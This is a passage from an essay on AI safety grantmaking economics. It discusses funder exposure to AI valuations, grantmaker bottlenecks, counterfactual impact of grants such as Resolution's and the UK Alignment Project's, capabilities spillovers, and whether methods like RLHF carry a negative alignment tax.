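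Much of the separate funding for safety comes from fortunes that grow when AI companies succeed, so it depends on capabilities in a way that citations don't record. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the funders behind Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are heavily exposed to AI. He asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted thought this might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less in such a world. That would be true if the crash reflected a real slowdown in capabilities, but not if investors panicked while the research continued.

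### What extra money buys

Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers estimates that a new colleague would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. If so, another $30 million donated to Coefficient Giving may produce no extra research for some time.

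A commenter who sometimes allocates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want to rely less on one funder, and others are waiting for a decision. Some could do useful work with more money, but the work wouldn't meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The last reason matters most for the third premise, because it implies that extra money does buy more safety research, but the next project is worth less than the average one.

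Some grants mainly move people who already work on safety from one organisation to another. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $52 million of this depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution's founding team came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a small alignment research organisation. These people would probably have done alignment research anyway. The grant may still make them more productive by paying for computing power and a larger team, but its effect is the difference between what they do at Resolution and what they would have done in their old jobs.

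Manifund, a platform for small grants, gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calculates that if this grant were an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all such grants. That value comes from what a later funder was willing to pay and does not measure how much research anyone produced. The calculation also assumes that Timaeus would not have found another first donor.

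The Alignment Project could supply better evidence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, leaving 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded. That is far too few to measure an effect on citations, but the institute could ask those 41 applicants what they did next. The grants probably added little if 30 of them found other money and did the work anyway, but a lot if most went back to other subjects.

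The answer may differ for newcomers. The 60 projects include one by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Established economists can easily work on other things, so a grant that persuades them to work on alignment plausibly adds more alignment research than one that pays a full-time alignment researcher to continue.

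When the institute announced these awards, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This interruption could help test the third premise. If people who had planned to apply turn to other subjects, that would mean alignment research depends heavily on this kind of money.

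### When a spillover counts as a cost

Outward spillovers are usually a reason to subsidise research, but for alignment research that depends on what the funder thinks of faster capabilities progress.

Funders can reach opposite conclusions about a grant from the same measurements if they value faster capabilities research differently. A hypothetical £1 million grant produces safety benefits worth £900,000 and also speeds up capabilities research, which is worth £400,000 to the users of AI. A government that wants economic growth adds the two and values the grant at £1.3 million, more than it costs. A philanthropist who thinks faster progress does £400,000 more harm than good subtracts that amount and values the grant at £500,000, less than it costs.

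The UK government presents the Alignment Project partly as economic policy. It argues that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, lack of trust. In one of the funded projects, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training more predictable, so that developers can steer it towards safer models. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training converge faster and improves performance. An official who wants economic growth would welcome those improvements, but someone who wants capabilities to slow down would count them against the project.

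People who want a slowdown need not stop funding alignment research because of this disagreement. With his own guesses as inputs, Christiano's formula, A × B × C, puts the harm at only 1% to 10% of the benefit, so the disagreement would mainly change decisions about projects with unusually large side effects.

Standard figures for the value of public research are misleading here. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending attracts an average of £2 in private research spending. If a pound spent on alignment did the same, it would matter a great deal whether companies spent the £2 on alignment or on more capable models.

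### Safety methods that companies would fund anyway

An alignment tax is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned rather than building an unaligned one. Some alignment researchers have suggested that it could be negative, because certain methods make a system both safer and more useful. Their main example is RLHF, which every leading company adopted because its models would otherwise have been less competitive. They also mention rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning rather than only for the final answer, and cite OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence, although OpenAI has not said publicly whether it trained o1 that way.

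The proponents want researchers to look for more such methods. They argue that companies will build more capable AI whatever safety researchers do, so the best methods are those that companies must adopt to keep up.

RLHF is not an entirely clear example of a safety method that pays for itself. It trains a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, but only the helpfulness obviously makes the product better. A company that dropped the refusals would probably lose little capability and might please some users, so refusals may still be a small commercial disadvantage even if RLHF as a whole pays for itself. And if the company could gain more capability by spending the same money elsewhere, it gives up that extra capability by choosing the safety method.

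A more serious objection is that a negative tax on today's products would not make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. A method could make chatbots more pleasant and more profitable while leaving the hardest part of alignment unsolved. One critic argues that RLHF is harmful because it hides failures and makes AI more profitable. Proponents reply that models trained without RLHF would more readily help people build weapons.

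If companies will pay for methods with a negative alignment tax, philanthropic and public money adds little by funding them too. Tsoy models safety work of this kind, such as RLHF and adversarial training, which lowers a firm's costs by preventing accidents. In that case, separate funders should favour work that companies have little reason to fund, such as tests for harms to third parties, theory that isn't expected to lead to a product, and safeguards that make a model slower or less popular.

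The argument is weaker for methods nobody has invented yet. Companies may adopt a profitable safety method but refuse to pay for a long search that would help their competitors just as much. A funder could pay for the early work and stop once the first company uses the result. How much this achieves depends on how long companies would have taken to find the method themselves. Habryka and Christiano disagreed about this in the case of RLHF.

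Methods with a positive tax may go unused even after a funder has paid for them. The funder may therefore also need to pay for work on regulation or safety standards, or choose methods whose tax is small enough for a careful company to accept.
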